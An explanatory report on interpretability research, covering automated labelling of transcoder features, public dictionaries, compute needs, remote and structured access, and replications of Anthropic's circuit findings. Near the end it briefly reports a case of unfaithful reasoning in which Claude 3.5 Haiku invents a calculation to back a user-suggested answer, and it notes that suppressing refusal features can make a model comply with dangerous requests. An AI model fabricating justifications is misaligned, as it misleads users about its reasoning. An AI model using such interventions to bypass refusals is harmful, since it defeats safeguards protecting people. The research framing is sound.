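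A person or a language model then writes a short description from this evidence. Researchers call this automated interpretation when a language model does it. Neuronpedia displays the descriptions, while a locally installed circuit-tracer shows only the evidence. Researchers with their own dictionaries can use EleutherAI's Delphi library to generate and score descriptions.

Neuronpedia's older labelling method gave a language model the texts and activations but not the tokens that the feature promotes. It often failed on features that predict the next token rather than respond to the current one. For example, it labelled one feature "citation numbers", although the token after the feature's strongest activation was always "8". Lin introduced a method that also gives the model the promoted tokens and the tokens that follow the strongest activations, and it labelled the same feature "say 8".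 Lin also instructs the model to keep labels very short, because long ones clutter a graph. He warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns across longer texts, though he had not found an example.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, to describe and group roughly 585 features for about 60 cents, or about a tenth of a cent each. At the same rate, the 426,000 features of the Gemma Scope transcoders would cost about $440, and the CLT with 2.5 million features about $2,600. These estimates exclude the cost of finding the texts, which Patel and colleagues took from Neuronpedia. A group tracing only a few prompts can save money by describing only the features that appear in its graphs.

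### Scoring the descriptions

One way to score a description is simulation, in which a second language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A simpler test is detection, in which a language model picks the right item from several candidates. When Patel and colleagues showed a judge the evidence for one feature and ten descriptions, it chose the correct description 80% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they showed it one description and ten texts, five of which activated the feature, it identified 85% of the texts that activated the feature, compared with 50% for guessing.

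These are good scores, but the judge still chose another feature's description over the correct one about one time in five. In a chain of three features, all three descriptions would therefore pass only about half the time. Researchers should read the underlying texts for any feature that an explanation depends on.

A feature description based on a highlighted word and its neighbours may also miss what triggered the feature. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured which earlier tokens caused individual MLP neurons to activate in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Transcoder features may behave in the same way.

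### Why grouping by hand takes so long

Patel and colleagues report that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Their Gemma graphs had about 585 features per graph, even after stricter pruning than the default. Reading the evidence for every feature in one graph would take almost ten hours at one minute per feature, so people have to choose which features to examine. Hanna's team annotated 15 graphs by hand, including the one for the Michael Jordan prompt, and grouped an average of about 34 features per graph.

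A researcher can't group features reliably from their descriptions alone. A feature that activates on "is" might represent that word, or it might prepare the model to name a capital city. Many features respond to several unrelated things, only one of which matters for the prompt. The researcher also has to decide how fine the groups should be. In a graph about Dallas, Texas should have its own group, while neighbouring states can share one.

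### Automating the supernodes

Three methods from 2026 use different evidence to address the problem. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tests each feature on a few extra prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model wrote variations on the same subject. One feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt and looked like a detector for that word. In a variation that ended with "the capital city", its strongest response by far was on the "the" just before "capital", so fixed rules labelled it "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

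The automatic method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight groups, while a person had placed 21 features in five groups. To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state and amplified the Dallas, Texas and Austin groups. The model then answered "Austin" for 40 of the states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the person's groups. It never gave that answer with random features matched in number and layer.

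This is strong evidence that the groups affect the output. It doesn't show that they are better than human-made groups, since the difference is only two states and the groups to be suppressed came from the automatic method in both cases. A state also counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. The method was less reliable on other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 78% of pairs of book characters but only 19% of pairs of paintings. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words and did not transfer well to French.

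Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, cluster the units in a graph directly from the attribution data. For each unit, they calculate how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the unit raised or lowered each likely output. They group units that are similar on both measures, combining the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. This prevents a unit that promotes "Austin" from joining one that suppresses it just because both respond to "Dallas". With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

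The researcher still has to choose the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues tested the method on MLP neurons, though it would also accept transcoder features. They also had a language model describe eight groups that people had made, and compared its descriptions with those of a human expert:

| What the description covers | Human score | Language model score |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
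| Which outputs it promotes or suppresses | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The scores are correlations from the simulation test. The language model did better on outputs partly because Arora and colleagues kept the best of 20 descriptions it wrote for each group. Another language model did the scoring, and it may have found a similar system's wording easier to use.

Patel and colleagues chose the simplest approach and asked GPT-5 mini to group the features based on their descriptions. The model first forms groups from the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, leaving out those that seem irrelevant. In a final pass, it merges duplicate groups, drops unhelpful ones and moves misplaced features. Grouping the 40 to 80 features in a heavily pruned graph costs about 5 cents.

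They compared the results with the 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a judge read a group's description and had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activated features in the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
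| Automatic, top 50 features only | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic method for two reasons. It checks whether descriptions match, and GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing descriptions, whereas a person may group features by their role in the graph. The test also takes its wrong answers from ungrouped features in the same graph. People leave hundreds of features ungrouped, including some that would fit the group, but the full automatic run has already removed most of those. The two methods do about equally well on the second test, which relies on the original texts. Automatic groups therefore seem about as coherent as human ones, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

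For 97 of 100 prompts that asked for the capital of the state or country containing a given place, the method also produced a group for that state or country, which is the expected intermediate step. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Two of the three failures were grouping errors. In the third, the pruned graph contained no suitable feature.

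Arithmetic was much harder. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one that computes the exact last digit and one that estimates the size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 groups. Most had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens", and only 12 names referred to any step in the calculation. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge still found the right feature 87% of the time. High scores therefore show that the members of a group resemble one another, but not that the groups help explain how the model reached its answer.

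Cheap annotation lets researchers search for interesting graphs instead of choosing prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, which at 5 cents each would cost about $50. A second language model rated the graphs and selected ten for people to read, and two of those were interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active even though the text did not mention water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

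## Which models can outside researchers trace, and with what resources?

As of late 2026, the largest model that outsiders can trace with ready-made dictionaries is Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. Anyone can trace a few smaller models in a browser for free. Outsiders lack a full set of transcoders for most larger open-weight models, and for closed models such as Claude, they also lack the weights.

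### The public dictionaries

A full attribution graph needs a transcoder for every MLP layer, so a dictionary's type and the layers it covers matter more than its number of features. The table combines the catalogue on Hanna and colleagues' package page, the releases that Neuronpedia listed in November 2026, and two other sets that circuit-tracer can load, one from Bluelightai and one from Meta.

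| Model | Type | Trainer or publisher | Released | Full graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLT | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | 2024 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | SAE | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | 2024 | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT, two sizes | Hanna and Piotrowski | 2025 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PLT and CLT | Hanna and Piotrowski | 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | PLT | Hanna and Piotrowski | 2025 | Yes |
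| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | CLT | Bluelightai | 2025 | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLT and SAE | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) | December 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | CLT | Circuit-tracer catalogue | By 2026 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | PLT with TopK | Zhao and colleagues, Meta | Supported since April 2026 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | SAE | Andy Arditi | By 2026 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | SAE | Goodfire | 2025 | No |
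| Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 27B | SAE | Alibaba (Qwen Scope) | By May 2026 | No |
| Gemma 4 | SAE | David Chanin | By November 2026 | No |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) was the biggest single addition. It covers the whole Gemma 3 family and raised the limit on model size from 14 to 27 billion parameters. It includes dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models, which Google trained further to follow requests. For Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, circuit-tracer's demonstration applies the base model's transcoders to the instruction-tuned version. Few outside groups could repeat the project, which required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion dictionary parameters.

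OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is the largest model with a ready-made CLT, but the catalogue lists no quality measurements for that CLT. The CLT's file name contains "131k", which could be the number of features per layer or in total. The names of the Gemma and Llama CLTs give totals, but 131,072 does not divide evenly among this model's 24 layers, so a per-layer count is more likely. The CLT would then have about 122 billion parameters, roughly six times as many as the model. Anyone planning to use it should check the download size and measure its replacement score first.

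A model's presence on Neuronpedia doesn't mean it can be traced, because the site also hosts several other tools. For example, Neuronpedia lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, but circuit-tracer's catalogue has no transcoders for either.

### Why SAEs at a few layers are not enough

Many of the newer releases cover a single layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists SAEs for layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B, layer 31 of Qwen3.5-27B and layer 32 of Olmo 3 32B, among others. Researchers can use such an SAE to see which concepts the model represents halfway through its computation, and to steer the model by strengthening or weakening a feature. But the SAE doesn't replace an MLP, so they can't use it to explain how the model produced those concepts or what later layers did with them.

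A transcoder for the same single layer would hardly help. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so the other 27 would have no transcoder, and their entire MLP outputs would enter the graph as error nodes. The graph could show only influence that reached the output through that one layer's features, or directly through attention and the residual stream.

SAEs at every layer support an older type of circuit, in which software estimates how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. An MLP sits between the two features, and its effect is nonlinear, so the estimate may fail for larger changes. Transcoders avoid this problem, and Hanna and colleagues describe the edges in transcoder circuits as more accurate.

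### From a browser to a cluster

Researchers with only a browser can use Neuronpedia, which computes graphs on its own hardware. It started with Gemma 2 2B and added Qwen3-4B in August 2025. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia supported Gemma 3, but they didn't say which sizes. In April, Lin and colleagues added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also represent attention.

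Prompts on the site have to be short. When Qwen3-4B became available, the limit was 64 tokens (Lin 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). It has probably risen since, because *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin 2026) describes a faster engine that lets the site accept more tokens and more requests per user, though it gives no new figures. Circuit-tracer's package page mentions browser interventions only for Gemma 2 2B.

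Researchers can trace Gemma 2 2B on the free tier of Google Colab, which runs Python notebooks on Google's machines. The free tier offers an Nvidia T4 with 15 GB of GPU memory, plus 12.7 GB of ordinary memory. Gemma 2 2B is the only model Hanna and colleagues support there, but users can compute graphs, display them and run interventions. The Llama 3.2 1B notebook needs a local GPU even though that model is about half the size, so model size is not the only constraint.

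**One larger GPU**
Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Much of that memory can go to the transcoders' encoder vectors. The table shows the estimated memory needed at 16 bits per number, excluding working space. The estimates use the 164,000 features per layer that Hanna and colleagues list for Qwen3-4B.

| Model and dictionary | Model | Encoders | Total |
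|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features per layer | 5 GB | 2 GB | 7 GB |
| Qwen3-4B, 164,000 per layer | 8 GB | 30 GB | 38 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B, 16,000 per layer | 54 GB | 11 GB | 65 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B, 262,000 per layer | 54 GB | 175 GB | 229 GB |

Loading the encoders on demand avoids most of the memory use listed in the third column but takes more time. For Gemma 3 27B, only the smaller dictionary fits on an 80 GB H100 along with the model. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the transcoders trained on every layer for attribution graphs and suggests the 16,000-feature versions when compute is a constraint, although wider dictionaries allow a richer analysis.

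A 40 GB card is too small for Gemma 3 27B at this precision. In November 2025, the NNsight backend that Gemma 3 requires could not move parts of the model out of GPU memory during attribution. The library is also designed to run the model on a single GPU, and it did not support Apple GPUs. The GPU sizer in Lin's open-source interp-engine recommends a card for a given model and task.

Circuit-tracer uses one GPU, so an eight-GPU machine does not automatically let it trace a larger model. The extra GPUs are more useful for training dictionaries, such as Draye and colleagues' CLT for Llama-3.2-1B or a set of PLTs for a model that has none.

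Training a CLT for an 8-billion-parameter model requires a cluster; Zhuo and colleagues used 128 GPUs. Tracing a prompt with the trained CLT takes far less hardware, so a well-funded group can train one and many groups with a single GPU can then use it.

### Remote access through NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run experiments on large open-weight models that they couldn't host themselves. The US National Science Foundation funds it through a $9 million award to Northeastern University, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The models run on computers at the University of Illinois, including machines with Nvidia H200 and A40 GPUs. NDIF gives users a free access key.

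*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service works. A researcher writes ordinary Python code that reads or changes a model's activations. NNsight records the operations and their order in an "intervention graph" instead of running them immediately. This graph is a list of instructions, unrelated to an attribution graph. NNsight sends it to the server, which carries out the operations while the model runs and returns the results the researcher asked to keep. Several users can share one loaded copy of a model, so each avoids the cost of hosting it.

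The models available through NDIF include Llama 3.1 405B, which is 15 times the size of Gemma 3 27B, and gpt-oss-20b, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues said they hoped to connect circuit-tracer to NDIF "in the near future", so that users could compute graphs and run interventions there. There is no public sign that the connection works yet. The package page for version 0.5.0 describes the NNsight option without mentioning NDIF, and NDIF's home page does not mention circuit-tracer. It would be safer for researchers to check with either team before planning a project around the connection.

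Even a working connection would not make every hosted model traceable. Circuit-tracer's catalogue has no set of transcoders for Llama 3.1 405B, and training one would require a lot of data. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the inputs and outputs of its MLPs take up about 8.3 MB per token at 16 bits, or 8.3 petabytes for a billion tokens. That is far too much to download from a shared service like NDIF, so the transcoders would have to be trained next to the model. The obvious first candidate for remote tracing is gpt-oss-20b, since NDIF hosts it and a CLT already exists.

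Researchers can already use NDIF to test whether ideas from a smaller model's graph hold in a larger model. For example, they could run Llama 3.1 405B on two prompts, copy the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. This would test whether the larger model stores a piece of information at that layer and token, but it would not identify the features involved.

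### How far is the frontier?

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, 37 times as many as Gemma 3 27B. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes training an SAE on it. Goodfire modified SGLang, a program for serving large models quickly, to save the residual stream at one layer. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could collect activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB. Goodfire then used the SAE's features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it.

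Goodfire's single SAE covers one layer, which is enough for steering but not for a graph. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, and a full set of PLTs would need the input and output of every MLP, or 122 vectors per token instead of one. These would take up about 4 petabytes if they compressed as well as Goodfire's data. To avoid storing them all at once, a team could repeat Goodfire's run for each layer. At 480 GPU-hours per run, collecting the data would take about 29,000 GPU-hours, six times the estimate for Zhuo and colleagues' entire Qwen CLT.

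Training the PLTs would be more manageable. With 65,536 features, one layer's transcoder would have about 940 million parameters and need 11 GB of memory to train, not counting activations. A CLT with the same number of features per layer would have about 917 billion parameters, nearly as many as Kimi K2. Training it would take about 11 TB of memory, the capacity of 138 H100s. PLTs are therefore the realistic choice for a model this large, even though CLTs score somewhat better on small models.

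Kimi K2 is also a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, like many of the largest open-weight models. Each MoE layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Kimi K2's router chooses 8 of 384 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. This keeps arithmetic low, but all the experts still have to be in memory, and Goodfire had to spread the model across eight GPUs.

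The router complicates the design of the transcoder. One option is to treat the whole layer as a single MLP and train one transcoder on its combined output. But a small change in the input can make the router choose different experts, so the output may jump, and the transcoder's features have to reproduce those jumps. The alternative is to train a transcoder for each expert and freeze the router's choices, as the method already does with attention patterns. The graph would then not explain why the router chose those experts. Each expert would also process only about 2% of the tokens on average, so each transcoder would need roughly 48 times as much text to get the same number of examples.

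The CLT for gpt-oss-20b is the best available tool for studying these problems, since that model is also an MoE, with 32 experts per layer. The results might not carry over to a model with 384 experts per layer.

The backward passes that compute an attribution graph go through the attention layers and the residual stream but stop at the MLP outputs, so in an MoE model they never go through the experts. After one forward pass through the full model, a program could in principle unload the experts and compute every edge from the recorded activations, the attention weights and the transcoders. Most of an MoE model's parameters are in its experts, so this could save a great deal of memory. Circuit-tracer would need substantial changes to work this way, because it is designed to run with the full model on one GPU.

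Long prompts are also difficult to trace, even in small models. With circuit-tracer's command-line limit of 7,500 features, a graph can include an average of about 117 features per token for a 64-token prompt, 7.5 for a 1,000-token prompt, and less than one for a 10,000-token prompt. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each graph explains only one of them. A researcher tracing a long chain of reasoning would therefore have to choose a few important tokens and accept a very incomplete graph for each.

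### What would it take to trace a closed model?

Commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer only what NDIF calls black-box access, which doesn't show the computation inside the model. To trace such a model, outside researchers would need the lab to provide transcoders, the attribution computed from them, and a way to run interventions. The lab could do this without sharing the weights.

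The broadest form of remote access would resemble NDIF, with researchers' code running beside the model on the lab's servers. Researchers could then train their own dictionaries and check the lab's attribution code. In the narrowest form, the lab would compute graphs for prompts that outsiders chose and return the files. That would improve on the graphs Anthropic has published, because Anthropic chose those prompts itself. But outsiders would have to trust the lab's dictionaries and software, and they couldn't test a graph unless the service also ran interventions for them.

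Under structured access, a lab keeps the weights and lets approved researchers use the model through a controlled interface. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when Bucknall and Trager published *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which NDIF cites.

So far, labs have mostly supported this kind of research by releasing models separate from their commercial ones. Google publishes the Gemma models, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss-20b and a small experimental model, trained on Python code, with unusually few connections between its parts. Outside researchers can test the method on these models. A mechanism they find in Gemma may well exist in Gemini too, but they can't confirm that from Gemma alone.

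Labs have understandable reasons to refuse deeper access, including the risk of copying. A competitor could use the activations recorded for training a transcoder to train a more exact copy of the MLP layer. The activations would also reveal the number of layers and their width, which companies often keep secret. A service that returned only pruned graphs would reveal much less, though the edges and feature descriptions might still help a competitor.

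Interventions also carry a safety risk. To test a graph of why a model refused a dangerous request, a researcher would suppress the features that seem to cause the refusal. If the graph is right, the model may then comply. A lab could reduce this risk by vetting researchers, restricting prompts or blocking the output of certain experiments, but each restriction would make it harder for outsiders to check the lab's safety claims.

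Goodfire found that model-serving programs combine tokens from unrelated requests into one batch and split long prompts into pieces, so its team had to write code to match each activation to the right text. On a commercial service, a mistake in that code could expose one customer's data to another. Running a separate copy of the model for researchers would avoid this risk, but it would use GPUs that could otherwise serve paying customers.

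These objections are strongest for a lab's newest models. Claude 3.5 Haiku no longer earns Anthropic money on its own platform, so copying it would do less commercial harm, although its design may resemble that of later models. The best-known published graphs also come from this model. Giving vetted researchers access to a retired model would be the least risky way for a lab to let others check its findings.

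### Anthropic's newer methods on open-weight models

Anthropic has been more open with several of its 2026 methods than with the dictionaries behind its 2025 graphs. In January 2026, its Fellows programme released the Assistant Axis, a way to measure and limit how far a model drifts from its usual assistant persona. The release included code and a demonstration on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

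Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) followed in May. An NLA consists of two language models, one that describes an activation vector in English and another that tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Anthropic published a library for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. On Neuronpedia, each user can make 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request. Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs sometimes give plausible but false descriptions.

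The Jacobian lens, which came out in July, lists words that a model seems to represent internally but hasn't written. When a Qwen model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered correctly, and the top entry in the lens was "spiders". The code is public, and *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B.

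These methods already work on larger models than circuit tracing does. At least for NLAs, one reason is that each released version reads a single layer, whereas an attribution graph needs a transcoder for every layer. Because an NLA reads only one layer, its output has no edges to show how one concept led to another. A researcher could still use an NLA to check a feature's label or to decide which tokens to trace.

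The public code has also made outside attempts possible. Andy Xu trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin found it "surprisingly workable" for simple concepts but could not reproduce more complex results with it, such as evidence that a model plans ahead when writing poetry.

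## Which published findings have been reproduced?

Outside researchers have had the most success reproducing Anthropic's account of two-step recall. They have also reproduced much of its account of how models separate meaning from language. There is less evidence on the more complex findings, such as planning ahead for a rhyme, and the results are more mixed.

### Replications from before circuit tracing

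Outside researchers were replicating Anthropic's interpretability work well before 2025. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and found many interpretable features. According to Anthropic's summary, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the work on an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Training a dictionary of 16,384 features took him about 12 hours on one GPU.

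Nanda reproduced the main result. After excluding features that almost never activated, he examined eight and could interpret six, including one for headlines and one for phrases such as "and I". Replacing the MLP layer with the dictionary's reconstruction recovered 92% of the predictive performance lost by deleting the layer.

The mix of features was very different, however. About 60% of Nanda's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, versus 7% in the Anthropic dictionary he used for comparison. Almost all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, which reappeared when he trained a second dictionary from a different random start. He could not work out what this direction meant. A reader suggested that the features were slowly dying, and Nanda found the argument persuasive. He had also used a simpler method than Anthropic's to reset unused features, and he disclosed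 a bug that affected the lengths of the decoder vectors, so the discrepancy may come from the training procedure.

Anthropic used a crosscoder to compare a base model with its chat version, giving each feature a separate decoder vector for each model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) later repeated this comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384 features and 400 million tokens. As in Anthropic's results, most features fell into three groups: shared features, with decoder vectors of similar length in both models; features with a long vector only in the base model; and features with a long vector only in the chat model. The vectors of shared features mostly pointed in the same direction in both models, with a few exceptions that Anthropic had also seen.

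About 225 features were specific to the chat model and only about 60 to the base model. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup. They looked closely at only a handful of features and chose the most interesting ones to show, so their evidence for the three groups is stronger than their evidence for what the features mean.

### Two-step recall: Dallas, Texas, Austin

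Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Anthropic found Texas features between the Dallas features and the answer in its graph, which suggests that the model identifies the state before retrieving its capital. Hanna and colleagues traced the same prompt in Gemma 2 2B, using their CLT of 2.5 million features, and also found Texas features. Their saved diagram groups six of these, in layers 4 to 20, all at the position of "Dallas". A second graph, for a prompt about Oakland, contained California features.

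To test whether these features determined the answer, the team swapped one state for the other. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The original values presumably came from the Oakland prompt, since a feature that is inactive on the Dallas prompt would stay at zero. They applied the change across layers 16 to 21, which is late enough for all the altered features to have an effect. The most likely next tokens changed as follows:

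| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

The answer changed to "Sacramento", the capital of the new state, as the two-step account predicts. That result would be unlikely if the California features had merely disrupted the model. However, the changes to the features were large, and no feature can reach −4 times an activation on its own. The test therefore shows that the features can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute at their normal strength.

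The paper gives two versions of the prompt, so anyone repeating the test should try both. The text uses the wording above, but the chart of probabilities is labelled "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

Lindsey and colleagues also found paths in Gemma's graph for the second wording that run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the two-step route is only part of the computation. The model may have learned to associate the two cities directly. This could explain why "Austin" kept a probability of 0.087 after the intervention, although an incomplete set of Texas features would have the same effect.

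Later work makes this the best-supported of the reproduced findings. Birardi and Paulo's swaps between states and Patel and colleagues' tests on 100 similar prompts both support the two-step account. Neither team had trained Gemma's dictionaries or written circuit-tracer.

### Language and meaning

Anthropic also reported that Haiku represents the meaning of an answer separately from the language it answers in. Hanna and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with their Spanish version of the Michael Jordan prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". The 13 language features form a separate group from the basketball features and are all in the last nine of the model's 26 layers.

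The team then set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout the prompt and kept them there while the model wrote. Gemma normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". With this change, it switched to English but stayed on basketball, writing "basket for the Boston Celtics", although Jordan never played for the Celtics. The team published only one pair of continuations, so we know the switch is possible but not how often it works.

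*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studied the question more systematically. The team trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%. Four of the models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and four had 4 layers and about 68 million. Another 12-layer model was trained without English. The team trained a CLT for each model and also examined Llama-3.2-1B.

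For each feature $f$, they counted how often it was active on text in each language and calculated a multilingual score:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is language $l$'s share of the text sequences on which the feature was active. A feature that is active only on German scores 0, one that is equally active on German and French scores 0.43, and one that is equally active on all five languages scores 1.

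In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern. This supports Anthropic's account that concepts are shared across languages in the middle of the model and features are language-specific near the end.

The pattern also appeared in the model trained without English, where scores peaked in layers 5 and 6. A model can therefore develop shared representations without any English, although some earlier studies had suggested that models translate other languages into English internally. English still had an influence where it was present, with the overlap between its features and those of other languages increasing from 77% to 84% as its share of the training data rose.

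The 4-layer models did not reproduce the pattern, and all their layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop the pattern. But the 4-layer models were trained on translated children's stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Switching the output language only partly worked. The team turned off one language's features in the late layers and added those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language moved well up the model's ranking, but making it the top choice usually required changing more features or trying several intervention strengths. The paper's conclusion that these interventions "reliably shift" the output language is too strong.

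The graphs also suggest a reason for the models' weaker performance in Arabic. The tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the first few layers mainly reassembled them. Harrasse and colleagues released their models and CLTs, so others can check the graphs without repeating the training, which took thousands of GPU-hours.

### Circuits already known from other methods

GPT-2 tends to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. Michael Hanna and others had already described a circuit for this task when Goodfire traced it with CLTs.

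According to Lindsey and colleagues, Goodfire found interpretable features that help the model complete the task, but they differed somewhat from what the earlier circuit showed. Some were very specific. One was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, which is better than guessing but often wrong. Another responded to odd years by promoting even ones, which seems unrelated to the task.

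The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Sparse training favours features that are active on few inputs, so a CLT could divide a general comparison into many narrow cases. Goodfire's team noted that combining graphs for many different years might reveal the more general mechanism. Until someone does this, Goodfire's result confirms only that CLTs find features relevant to the task, not that they recover the known circuit. A similar problem arises with addition, where graphs show features for particular combinations of numbers but other methods find a more general structure.

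Reproduction has succeeded more clearly for work on language processing. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" is ambiguous because "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Hanna and Aaron Mueller found features in Llama-3.2-1B that track clause boundaries and help the model choose between these readings. Changing these features changed how the model continued the fragment. Transcoder graphs also pointed to features for the end of a clause and the subject of a sentence.

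### Planning, refusal, hallucination and unfaithful reasoning

Most public work has used small models, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours studied in these models are often less "exciting" than those found in Haiku. A small model may lack the behaviour originally studied, in which case its graphs cannot be used to test the original finding.

**Planning a rhyme.** Anthropic found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words are active before the second line begins. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looked for similar planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. The evidence for planning was better in a simpler task, where a feature for a coming word such as "accountant" led the model to write "an" instead of "a". This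 ability grew with model size.

The result partly reproduces Anthropic's finding and suggests that model size explains some of the difference. The outside attempt with a natural language autoencoder failed to reproduce the evidence of planning in poetry, but it used a different method and a very small model, so it provides little evidence about Anthropic's Haiku model.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how models find a word that rhymes with "bent". The graphs contained features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", and others specific to "-ent". The team could not tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder had split one rule into several features. The experiment does not test whether the model planned the rhyming word in advance.

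**Refusal.** According to Anthropic, Haiku combines features for specific kinds of harmful request into a more general one, which then leads to a refusal. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that researchers had published case studies of refusal, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) and unfaithful reasoning, but had not yet used circuits to study any of them systematically. Gemma Scope 2's transcoders for instruction-tuned models have since made a systematic study of refusal more practical.

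Anthropic reports that Haiku declines by default to answer questions about a person, and that features for familiar names suppress this response. When these features suppress it by mistake, the model can hallucinate an answer. Testing this in another model requires an open-weight model that also declines such questions by default. If a model simply guesses, researchers can study its errors but not this mechanism.

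Anthropic's examples include a case of unfaithful reasoning. A user suggests an answer to a difficult maths problem, and Haiku works backwards from it to invent a supporting calculation, so its written explanation does not show how it reached the answer. This case is harder to study than the Dallas prompt because a single graph cannot cover the whole explanation.

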